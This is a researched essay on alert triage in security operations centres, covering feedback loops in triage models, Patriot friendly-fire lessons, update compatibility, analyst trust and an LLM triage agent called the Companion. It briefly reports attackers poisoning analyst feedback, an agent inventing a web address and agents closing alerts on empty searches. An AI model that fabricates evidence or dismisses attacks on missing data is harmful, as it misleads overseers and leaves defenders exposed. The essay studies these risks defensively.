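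Software cannot reliably work out afterwards why an alert needed no action. The dataset released with *CORTEX* contains several thousand investigations, with the analysts' steps, queries and observations. It divides alerts that needed no action into four groups: expected behaviour, a flawed rule, faulty data and insufficient evidence. The CORTEX system had an F1 score of 0.86 for recognising alerts that needed no action, but only 0.69 for choosing the right group. The F1 score combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

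### How a model confirms its own closures

Suppose a model estimates what share of each type of alert is malicious, and closes all alerts of any type whose share is below 3%. In January, before the model goes live, analysts read all 1,000 alerts of one type and find 20 attacks, or 2%. From February, the model closes alerts of this type. Attackers then adopt a method that triggers these alerts, and in both February and March, 100 of the month's 1,000 alerts are attacks. The developer retrains the model at the end of each month on all the data since January.

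| What the developer does with the model's closures | Estimated share after February | Estimated share after March |
|---|---|---|
| Labels them benign | 20/2,000 = 1.0% | 20/3,000 = 0.7% |
| Leaves them out | 20/1,000 = 2.0% | 20/1,000 = 2.0% |
| Has analysts check a random 50 and scales up the result | 120/2,000 = 6.0% | 220/3,000 = 7.3% |

If the developer labels the closures benign, the model will rate these alerts as more likely to be harmless just as attacks become five times as common. Leaving the closures out avoids the false labels, but the model still has no training examples of the new attacks and closes all 200 of them.

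In the last row, analysts check 50 of the alerts closed in February and find five attacks. Each checked alert stands for 20, so the developer estimates that there were 100 attacks that month. Combined with January's results, this gives a new estimate of 6%, which is above the limit, so analysts read these alerts again in March. If the developer added the 50 checked alerts to January's 1,000 without scaling them up, the estimate would be 25/1,050, or 2.4%, and the model would keep closing these alerts. The model would also keep closing them if the sample contained no more than one attack, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

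AACT's developers remove its closures from the training data and send a sample of them to analysts. The learning-to-defer system has a related weakness. It stores each analyst's verdict and applies it to later alerts with the same features without another review, so it repeats any mistake the analyst made. Jalalvand and colleagues acknowledge that their design offers no way to revise a stored verdict, and suggest regular audits or having several analysts review an alert before the system stores the verdict.

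### Exceptions that outlive their reason

A suppression rule hides or closes all alerts of a given kind. Suppose the chemistry department retires its scanning machine, and a new server gets the old machine's network address. If the rule identifies the machine by its address, it will now hide alerts about scans from the new server on the first Monday of each month, and probably nobody will notice.

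Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts who face a constant stream of unhelpful alerts sometimes resort to blanket suppression rules, which create blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit. A suppression rule should therefore have an owner, a written reason and an expiry date. When the rule expires, the alerts return unless someone confirms that the reason still applies. The maintainer who exempted machine accounts because of Microsoft Defender upgrades wrote that reason beside the rule, so a later maintainer can check it.

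If hundreds of rules expire in the same week, people will probably renew them without reviewing them. Staggering the expiry dates would help, as would showing the owner how many alerts each rule hid and a few recent examples of those alerts.

### Loud complaints and false feedback

A developer who responds mainly to complaints may fix the wrong detector. Suppose one department complains about 40 false alarms a month from one detector, while analysts close 800 from another without reporting them. The developer will hear only about the first detector, although the second wastes far more time.

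Analysts' complaints also push a model mostly toward raising fewer alerts, since they rarely concern missed attacks. Suppose a model has a recall of 90%, and each of ten fixes for false alarms makes it miss 2% of the attacks it still catches. Recall will fall to about 74%. If the team compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a drop of two percentage points, every fix will pass. The team should also compare new versions with an older one that it trusts.

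When several organisations share a model, fixing one customer's false alarms may cause the model to miss attacks on another. AACT limits this problem by calculating rates for each customer as well as across all customers. The customer's own rates influenced AACT's predictions more than the shared rates did.

An attacker who can set off alerts may also be able to influence the feedback. If suspicious-looking activity repeatedly proves harmless, analysts will start to close the alerts, and a model that learns from them may later close an alert about a real attack. Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk because the attacker would have to keep up convincingly harmless activity, and would more likely try to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the data used to revise REFINE's instructions. Neither group's experiments included such an attacker, so the size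 of the risk is unknown. A team can reduce it by limiting how much a model changes in response to verdicts about one source or from one short period.

### Test sets, audit logs and second reviewers

A test set gradually becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions. REFINE accepts only instructions that catch every threat in its set of past alerts, so perfect recall on that set cannot show how well the agent will do later. A team should keep some confirmed attacks that developers never use for training or for choosing between versions. Successful intrusions are especially useful because they remain attacks even if the SOC changes what it escalates. The set should include rare attacks, which a sample of recent alerts may lack, and the team should add new ones as attackers' methods change.

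An audit log records who added or changed each label, exception or instruction, when and why, and which versions of the model used it. If an analyst turns out to have misunderstood one type of alert for a month, the developer can use the log to find the affected labels, correct them and retrain the model. At Sophos, where each alert keeps the history of its labels, retraining AACT takes about 26 minutes, so finding the bad labels is likely to take longer than replacing the model.

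A second reviewer should check changes that will make the system close more alerts, such as a broad exception or a benign verdict that applies to every identical alert. As in the random reviews of closures, this reviewer should not see the model's score or the first analyst's verdict. Checking every verdict this way would take too much time. Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to verdicts from experienced analysts and to those that several analysts agree on.

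## Telling operators about known weaknesses and model changes

Sophos can retrain its triage model in less than half an hour. Analysts take much longer to discover for themselves where a new version goes wrong, so a developer who already knows should tell them. Operators need to hear what the developer tested the model on, where it fails, what changed in the latest version, and what became of the errors they reported. For the classifier that flagged the chemistry department's scan, a notice about the next version might look like this:

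| What operators need to know | Example for version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| What the developer tested it on | Alerts from January to June; none from the new medical campus |
| Where it fails | Misses slow scans that contact fewer than ten machines an hour |
| What changed | Scans from inside the network now score lower than in version 4.2 |
| What became of reported errors | 14 of 20 false alarms fixed; the chemistry scanner has an exception for the first Monday of each month |

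A developer can write most of this from existing test results. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Tests had already revealed similar errors, but the crews' training had not covered them.

### How Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles

Patriot's radar follows an object, its software classifies the track, and a crew in a control van oversees the decision to fire. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

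The software looked for hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, so it was closer to a set of handwritten rules than to a trained classifier. One of these characteristics was the lack of a reply to a coded radio signal. Military aircraft answer the signal using "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, but missiles do not.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first loss. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them. Patriot sent an IFF signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed,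 and killed both men on board the Tornado.

Commanders then had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, according to the Arizona Daily Star, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. In Hawley's account, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18, whose pilot died.

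Several things went wrong in both cases, and only some of them were classification errors:

| Kind of failure | British Tornado | US F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The criteria were so broad that a descending aircraft met them | Radar interference looked like a ballistic missile |
| Identification equipment | The aircraft's IFF had a fault, and the battery had not loaded one set of codes | No role in Hawley's account |
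| Doctrine | The rules let a crew fire in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Launchers were on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode |
| Training | Crews learned to trust the system and got little practice in spotting false alarms | The officer did not know, or forgot, that "ready" would mean "fire" |

The failures needed different repairs, and better information about the classifier was only one of several things that might have saved the Tornado. The British board thought the developers should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have, instead of on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. It also concluded that a reply to Patriot's encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the shooting. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture,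 which might have shown them that the track was friendly.

The base rate of real threats was also very low for Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during about 41,000 coalition flights. The roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every million observations, it would have produced three false threats in three million observations.

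US units fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so their precision was 82%. Although a SOC's false alarms do not kill anyone, few SOCs have alerts that precise.

### What testing had shown, and what crews learned

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests found that Patriot misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and neither training nor the crews' written procedures covered it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army assumed that crews could compensate for the system's errors but never tested whether they could.

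Hawley is not certain whether users did not hear about the problems or heard about them and did little in response. The developers and testers may have failed to pass on a warning, or users may have received one that nobody turned into a new rule or exercise.

The identification equipment was a better-known problem. The Defense Science Board wrote that the equipment's poor performance in Iraq was no surprise after many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), too few aircraft had also been positively identified in exercises and tests in the region. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that most of these shortcomings were familiar to Patriot operators and to pilots, who feared flying in areas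 Patriot covered.

Crews may have known that IFF was unreliable without seeing what this meant for the classifier. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, silence is weak evidence that a track is hostile, but the software still counted it towards a hostile classification. A list of faults that described the two problems separately would not have shown crews how they were connected.

When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance also warned against using automatic mode. Hawley says the Army came to rely on this mode after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. He argued against this in a paper the following year, by his own account without success. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

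The public evidence that tests had revealed misclassification comes mainly from Hawley, because the Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are classified. He had also predicted trouble, and the losses confirmed his prediction. The board's public summary confirms that operators had learned to trust the software. The F/A-18 pilot's family alleged in a lawsuit that Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, knew before his death that the system often misidentified friendly targets. The reviews cited here do not make the same finding.

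It is also unclear how much a warning would have helped the Tornado's crew or the Patriot crew that fired on it. The British inquiry says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report says less than ten seconds. The inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. With a minute, the crew could have acted on a warning about descending aircraft, but with ten seconds they would have needed a rule, made in advance, about when to hold fire.

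After the war, the Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which stops Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly consents. Even a change that makes a system safer can leave its operators with outdated habits. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that his team was mildly surprised by how much new training such design changes required.

### Why a more accurate update can do harm

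Suppose a triage model gets 90 of 100 alerts right. Its analysts have learned which kinds of alert it gets wrong, so they investigate those ten themselves and accept its verdict on the rest. The developer then releases a version that gets 94 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

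The new version corrects all ten of the old version's errors but makes six new ones. If nobody tells the analysts, they will keep investigating the ten alerts that the model now classifies correctly and accept the six wrong verdicts. Because the analysts caught all of the old model's errors, the team will go from no mistakes to six, even though the new model is more accurate.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, propose a compatibility score to measure this problem. It is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right:

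compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right.

Here it is 84/90, or about 93%. A score of 100% would mean that the update introduced no new errors.

Researchers tested the effect of updates with an online game in which paid workers decided whether objects were defective. An AI assistant recommended an answer for each object. Players earned 4 cents if they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed for them, but they earned nothing for doing so. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted would break even on average. To make money, players had to learn when the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

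Halfway through the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the assistant now made errors only on objects they already knew it got wrong, such as small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that the assistant had previously got right. The first group did better than players whose assistant never changed, but the second group did worse, even with a more accurate assistant, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

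The payments help explain why. Out of 100 objects, a player who knew exactly when the original assistant failed would accept 80 recommendations and earn 320 cents. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors are among those 80 objects, and a player who kept accepting recommendations for them would earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the 15 errors were among the 20 objects the player already avoided, the player would still earn 320 cents, and could earn 340 after learning to accept the other five recommendations.

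An update could do more harm in a SOC than in the game. Players found out after every object whether they had been right, but analysts may never hear about an attack that they let the model close, so they could take much longer to adjust. The harm could also be smaller, because an experienced analyst can sometimes see from the alert that the verdict is wrong, while the objects gave players no way to work out the answer themselves.

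Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved the ranking of cases, but average compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. A 25-fold increase in data is a bigger change than most updates, so monthly retraining would probably produce more compatible updates.

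A developer can reduce the damage by penalising new errors during training:

total loss = L + λ × D.

*L* is the usual training loss, which grows as the model's prediction moves away from the right answer. *D* is the same loss, but only for cases the old model got right. With λ = 1, a mistake on one of those cases counts double. In the experiments, developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss.

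The compatibility score gives every case equal weight, so when attacks are rare, it can stay high even if the new model misses attacks the old one caught. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are attacks, and the old model correctly judges 45 attacks and 900 benign alerts. The new model gets the same 900 benign alerts right but misses five of those 45 attacks. Overall compatibility is 940/945, or 99.5%, but compatibility on attacks is 40/45, or 89%. A security team should ask for the attack figure as well as the overall one.

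### Updates to language-model triage agents

A SOC that uses another company's language model usually cannot add a penalty to the model's training. It can still calculate the compatibility score of the triage agent built on that model, because this requires only the agent's verdicts and the right answers. The developer should calculate the score after changing the model, its instructions or its tools, because any of these changes can affect which alerts the agent closes.

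In Canale's simulation, the two Gemini models gave analysts equally precise queues, but one closed many more attack alerts than the other. Analysts who judged the agent by their queue would therefore have been unlikely to notice a switch between the models. Chen and colleagues' comparison of REFINE with ACE showed that instructions matter too.

A change to a tool may be the easiest to overlook, because the developer may not think of it as a change to the agent. Suppose an engineer renames a field in the SIEM, and the agent's search for an account's logins now returns nothing. An agent that treats an empty search as a reason to close an alert, like most of those Tsegai and colleagues tested, would start closing alerts because of the new field name.

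A regression test can catch some of these changes before release. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same saved alerts and lists those that get different verdicts. Analysts then judge the listed alerts without seeing either verdict. This focuses their time on the cases the update affected, but it cannot reveal errors that both versions make.

The developer has to save the records that the agent looked up as well as the alerts, since the SOC may delete its logs. But a new version may run searches whose results nobody saved, and a broken connection to the SIEM won't show up in a test on saved records. A separate check of the live system can run a few searches that should always return a known record.

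Some verdicts may also change by chance, since not every agent will be as consistent as Canale's. The developer can estimate how many by running the old version twice on the same alerts. If the two runs differ on two alerts in 100, and the new version differs from the old on three, the new version has probably changed very little.

The notice to analysts should name the model version, any changes to the instructions and tools, and the kinds of alert on which verdicts changed. "Now closes more alerts about logins from new countries" is more useful than "improved reasoning". Canale, Chen and colleagues, and Tsegai and colleagues measured what their agents decided, but did not test whether such a notice helps analysts. The case for notices relies on older evidence, such as the game and Patriot.

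### Release notes, staged releases and shared error lists

Release notes reach every operator before they use the new version, but the developer can only describe changes that someone has noticed and is willing to report. Bansal and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to summarise a classifier's changes in a form people can understand, and that experts may not have time to relearn a model that changes frequently. Developers may also leave out bad news. A later version of Patriot's software was supposed to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq, but friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in its operational test. Hawley writes that the request to release it nevertheless contained "the usual 'all is well with the system' comments" and mostly left out the problems with operators' performance and training.

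Developers can warn operators about a weakness before they have a fix. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's tracking had become less accurate the longer its computer ran. The Register (2004) reports that two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy after eight hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. *Machine Failing* adds that technical specialists had not expected crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A clear instruction to restart the computer before it had run for eight hours might have protected the soldiers until the new software arrived.

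In a staged release, a few operators receive the new version first. This can reveal problems that nobody predicted, such as the rule against SMB1 that overwhelmed a SOC with alerts about ordinary file sharing. It is much less likely to reveal missed attacks. Suppose an update misses an extra one in ten attacks, and the SOC that tries it first faces five attacks in a month. The chance that at least one of them exposes the problem is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and it is lower if the SOC doesn't find out about every attack it misses. While two versions are in use, the alert screen should show which one produced the verdict, so that analysts don't compare notes on different models without realizing it. If the trial goes badly, the developer can return everyone to the old version.

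A shared error list that both operators and developers can add to stays useful between releases. Each entry should list the affected versions, a workaround, and who is working on the fix. For the agent with the broken search, the entry might read: "Version 2.1 closes alerts when the login search returns nothing. Check these closures by hand until 2.2." Analysts who find an error on the list don't have to investigate it from scratch, and they can see when their own reports led to a fix.

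If each entry includes a saved example, the developer can run all the examples on every new version and reopen any entry whose error has returned. The list needs pruning, because operators won't read hundreds of entries during a shift. It also needs restricted access, because an attacker could use it to learn what the classifier misses.

Patriot crews had too little time to look anything up before deciding, so operators like them have to learn about known errors in training. Since 2003, the Army has trained Patriot crews on incidents like those in Iraq and taught them how to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not practised.

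## When analysts trust, ignore or over-rely on the classifier

Patriot crews learned in training to trust their system, whereas SOC analysts form much of their opinion of a classifier from the alerts it sends them. From these alerts, they learn far more about its false alarms than about its misses. They may therefore stop investigating alerts that deserve attention, yet still assume that nothing is wrong when no alert appears.

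### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Analysts can trust a classifier in two ways, which researchers who study how people work with machines call compliance and reliance. Compliance means investigating promptly when the classifier flags something. Reliance means getting on with other work when it flags nothing, or leaving a case closed because a triage model classified it as benign.

False positives should make analysts less willing to act on alerts, because each alert is less likely to be real. Misses should make them less willing to assume they are safe when there is no alert, because the classifier may have failed to flag an attack. If a classifier catches nearly every attack but raises many false alarms, its analysts can be sceptical of its alerts and relaxed when there are none. If its alerts are nearly always right but it misses half of all attacks, they should trust its alerts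 and stay wary when there are none.

Analysts rarely get the information they need to make this adjustment. In the earlier example of a million events a day, the classifier caught 90 of 100 attacks and raised 1,000 false alarms. Suppose attackers change their methods and it now catches only 50. The analysts receive 1,050 alerts, and precision falls from about 8% to about 5%. From their queue, they would conclude that alerts are less worth acting on. But missed attacks, which don't appear in the queue, have risen from 10 to 50 a day, so the analysts should mainly be less confident that an event is safe when the classifier raises no alert.

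### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people respond to the next alarm more slowly or not at all. This cry-wolf effect is sometimes reasonable. If only 2% of a detector's alerts are correct, then by the cost rule for thresholds an analyst is right to skip them when a missed attack costs 10 times as much as a wasted investigation, but should investigate them when it costs 100 times as much.

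Distrust does more harm when it spreads from a bad detector to a good one. Suppose one detector raises 1,000 alerts a week, of which 20 are real, and another raises 50, of which 40 are real. If the alerts look alike in the queue, analysts see a single stream in which about 6% of alerts are real (60 of 1,050). They may then give little attention to the good detector's alerts, 80% of which are real. Developers could show each detector's recent precision beside its alerts, though the figure will be wrong if analysts have been closing alerts unread.

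People also seem to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people lost confidence in a statistical forecasting model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. Many avoided the model after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human. The experiments involved forecasts, so they are only indirect evidence about alert queues. But they suggest that an algorithm loses trust through the errors people see, which in a SOC include the false alarms analysts see all day but not the missed attacks that nobody discovers.

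Microsoft's phishing trial fits this pattern, since analysts took extra time over the agent's alarms but often accepted its wrong benign verdicts.

### Burnout among analysts who cannot change their tools

False alarms are harder to bear when reporting them makes no difference. The job candidate Korff interviewed had flagged the same ones every week until he burnt out. In *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (2015), Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues studied how analysts burn out. They spent six months doing anthropological fieldwork in a corporate SOC, then checked their explanation against field notes from a university's SOC.

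*Humans Are Dynamic — Our Tools Should Be Too* (Sundaramurthy, Wesch and colleagues, 2017) describes a model based on four years of fieldwork in five SOCs. An anthropologist trained computer science students to observe a workplace by working in it, and the students took jobs as analysts. The model links skills, empowerment, creativity and growth. Managers give skilled analysts more access and more freedom to depart from procedure. This freedom lets analysts deal creatively with unfamiliar cases, which is how they learn and gain further skills. The cycle can also run in reverse, because an analyst without access can only follow the written procedure, learns little from it, and so never earns the access.

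The article illustrates this with Adam, a composite of several analysts. Adam escalates anything that needs real investigation because he can't access the systems he would have to check. When an interesting alert arrives, one of his searches times out and another returns nothing. He has already reported the problem to his manager, who told him to document it. Adam's managers count the tickets he closes, so he gains nothing by spending longer on one.

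A burned-out analyst's decisions are weak evidence of whether the classifier deserves trust. Adam closes the easy cases and passes on the hard ones. Practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said burnout can also lead to over-reliance, because mentally exhausted analysts have less capacity to question a model's output. The same tired analyst might ignore a noisy detector and accept whatever a triage agent concludes.

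One of the student fieldworkers burnt out within a few weeks. He had to match records from different systems to find out which machine each malware alert concerned. This took about ten minutes per alert, and he handled at least 15 a day. The researchers worked with the analysts to build a tool that did the matching in ten seconds. The manager then told a compliance analyst to use the tool as well. Malware was not part of that analyst's job, and he found the tool too technical, so the researchers had to redesign its interface. Sundaramurthy and colleagues conclude that someone has to keep adapting a SOC's tools as the work changes.

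Tools were only one cause of burnout in these SOCs, alongside restricted access, rigid procedures and targets for closing tickets. The article gives no measurements of burnout before and after the new tool was introduced, so the evidence that better tools reduce burnout comes from the fieldworkers' observations.

### A triage agent that analysts could redirect

Xinming Ou, a computer scientist who co-wrote both burnout papers, also took part in a test of a more adaptable tool. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) report in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* on 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students joined as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts alongside student analysts, who numbered 10 to 20 at any time. The researchers found that analysts spent only a small part of their time on a ticket making a decision. They spent most of it copying a value from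 one system, pasting it into another and waiting for the result.

The researchers built an agent, the Companion, to do this gathering. Given a ticket, it looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted the address, and identifies the machine's owner. It then drafts a report with a verdict, supporting evidence and a recommended action. The Companion runs on language models hosted inside the university and can read records but not change them. Analysts can watch each step, ask questions or provide missing facts. They can also rewrite the agent's instructions, for instance to change the order of its searches, when it stops pursuing a lead or how it lays out the report. Each analyst can keep several versions of these instructions and switch between them.

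For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the managers considered experienced. Six of them used it on 108 tickets dated up to 31 July 2026. The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst eventually filed:

| Part of the draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it or agreed | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 | 91% |
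| Verdict | 72 | 67% |
| Recommendation | 74 | 69% |

Analysts tended to either use nearly all of a draft or write their own report. They valued the Companion's evidence even when they disagreed with its judgement. On 34 tickets they deleted the recommended action, but their reports on those tickets still reused almost as much of the draft as the others did.

The 69% for recommendations is inflated because it includes 38 tickets that the Companion called benign, for which it proposed no action that an analyst could delete. Analysts kept the recommendation on 36 of the other 70 tickets, about half.

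Breaking down the verdicts shows where analysts disagreed. The study's published counts imply these figures:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst less severe | Analyst more severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |

Many of the disagreements came from the analysts' local knowledge. Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 were for alerts about a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Attackers use these tunnels, but so do students with their own devices, and the analysts knew how common that was. The Companion judged seven tickets malicious that analysts judged benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the Companion and the rest matters of judgement. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked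 the traffic.

Banstola and colleagues suggest that this behaviour eases the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts did correct verdicts, and one asked where a web address had come from and found that the Companion had invented it. But they made nearly all their corrections to alarms and uncertain verdicts, and accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those may all have been right, but if one in 20 was wrong, the analysts missed about two attacks and the table would not show it. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and they point out that the analysts were not independent judges because they had read the Companion's reasoning. A blind review of the benign tickets would test whether analysts rely too much on the Companion when it raises no alarm.

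A developer who used the final reports as labels would also miss some cases where the Companion was uncertain. On 26 tickets, analysts deleted its statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Analysts also gave the Companion little feedback while they worked. On 91 of the 108 tickets, they sent it no message after the opening request, so on most of the tickets where they rejected its verdict, they never told it why.

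The three main users probably saved time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, compared with an estimated 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, within that analyst's estimate for complex tickets but well above the eight minutes estimated for routine ones. The measured times include interruptions, and the manual times are the analysts' own guesses.

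These three analysts supplied 100 of the 108 tickets, so the percentages largely describe their habits. Use was voluntary, so they may have chosen tickets they expected the Companion to handle well. The study covers one university SOC, and the people who built the tool also evaluated it. The tool was unofficial, and analysts used it at their own risk. They might check a tool less carefully if their managers had approved it.

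### What a screenshot can prove

The Companion was unpopular at first. Its early reports gave its search results as text, and analysts would not accept the text, although it was correct. One insisted on repeating every search by hand, which defeated the purpose of using the agent. In their own reports, analysts attached screenshots from the systems they had consulted.

On 28 May, the researchers changed the software to capture an image of the relevant page whenever the Companion looked something up. The model only produced text, so it could not have generated the images. Analysts had used the Companion on three tickets in more than four weeks before the change, and they used it on 105 afterwards. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of those 105. In the last four weeks for which the study gives figures, they ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through it.

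The similarity between draft and final report also rose, from a median of 50% to 97%. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50% on this measure, because it describes the same incident. Three tickets are too few for a reliable comparison, and Banstola and colleagues do not treat it as one. Analysts also had more time to get used to the tool, and some wrote their own instructions for it. The best evidence that the screenshots helped is that analysts had asked for this kind of proof and the researchers saw the analysts' attitude change when they got it.

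Analysts can check a screenshot much faster than they can repeat a search, but a screenshot only proves that the search returned a certain result. The agent may still draw the wrong conclusion from that result. In the Companion's one clear error, the alert mentioned a known piece of malware as background information. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the machine. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine but irrelevant. Screenshots also can't show that the agent skipped a search it should have made, which matters most when the agent calls an attack benign.

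### Does control improve decisions or only acceptance?

Banstola and colleagues claim that the more analysts shaped the Companion, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. They base this on how much of each draft survived:

| Instructions the Companion used | Tickets | Median similarity of draft and final report |
|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% |
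| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers' revision (middle row) changed only the layout of the report, yet similarity rose almost as much as it did with the analysts' own instructions. Much of the gain could therefore come simply from reports that need less reformatting. Analysts who already liked the Companion may also have been more willing to write instructions for it.

Forecasting experiments give better evidence that control increases acceptance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well 20 high school students had done on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using their own. In a second group, those who chose the model could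 adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a third, they could overrule ten of the model's 20 forecasts. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they predicted more accurately as a result. In a second experiment, the size of the changes they could make had little effect on their choice, so they seemed to need only some control. In a third, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to think it forecast better than they did. Limiting their adjustments led to better forecasts in the long run.

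The improvement did not require people to correct the model well. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which such adjustments often made forecasts worse. Suppose people's own forecasts are off by an average of 22 percentiles and the model's by 17.5, and 40% of people use the model when they cannot adjust it. The average error is then 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.6 × 22 = 20.2. If 80% use the model when they can adjust it, and their adjustments raise its error to 18.5, the average error falls to 0.8 × 18.5 + 0.2 × 22 = 19.2, because the gain from more people using the model outweighs the error their adjustments add. If everyone had used the model anyway, the adjustments would only have raised the average error from 17.5 to 18.5.

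So control improves decisions if the tool is better than the people using it and they would otherwise ignore it. Analysts may not know whether a triage agent is better than they are. If it misses attacks that they would have caught, persuading them to accept more of its verdicts will make the team's decisions worse.

Changing an agent's instructions can also have a far wider effect than changing one forecast. An analyst tired of reports about Cloudflare tunnels could tell the Companion to call them all benign. Its measured agreement with the analysts would then rise, but it would also call an attacker's tunnel benign without expressing doubt. Participants in the forecasting experiments could make at most 20 forecasts worse, and in some groups the rules limited how much they could change them.

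An experiment could test whether letting analysts edit the agent's instructions improves their decisions or just makes them accept more of its verdicts. Analysts would triage saved alerts with known answers, including some attacks that the agent wrongly calls benign. One group would use a fixed agent, a second could edit the agent's instructions, and a third would use instructions edited by someone in the second group but could not change them. If the second and third groups did equally well, the edits themselves would be useful. If the second group accepted more of the agent's verdicts than the third, including the wrong ones, the feeling of control would explain the difference.

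### Practitioners' fear of missed attacks

In their 2023 study, Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about machine-learning tools from before language models became common in SOCs. Thurner and colleagues count that study among several that found that adoption was low because practitioners doubted the tools' reliability. False alarms were a major concern in this earlier research.

In one study, 25 practitioners interviewed between January 2025 and April 2026 worried more about attacks that a language model might wrongly dismiss than about false alarms. Almost all of them put over-reliance at the top when rating five risks, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. The security chief of a large international company said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most still wanted to use the models, often because they felt that competitors and attackers left them little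 choice.

A SOC manager described how over-reliance might develop. People use a language model in daily life, find that it works, and start using it for security. One day they skip a review because that is easier, and nothing bad happens, so they skip more. Eventually the model is making decisions that nobody formally delegated to it. A few interviewees admitted that they did not always check the model's output. They blamed time pressure, inexperience and fatigue, and said people feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine.

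The South Florida study may have recorded an early stage of this. In its last weeks, one of the tool's main users said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst also reported having more time to investigate tickets in depth, so the remark may just mean that the tool was useful. It would be more worrying if the analyst could no longer do the work without it. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees expected this kind of skill loss to get worse over time.

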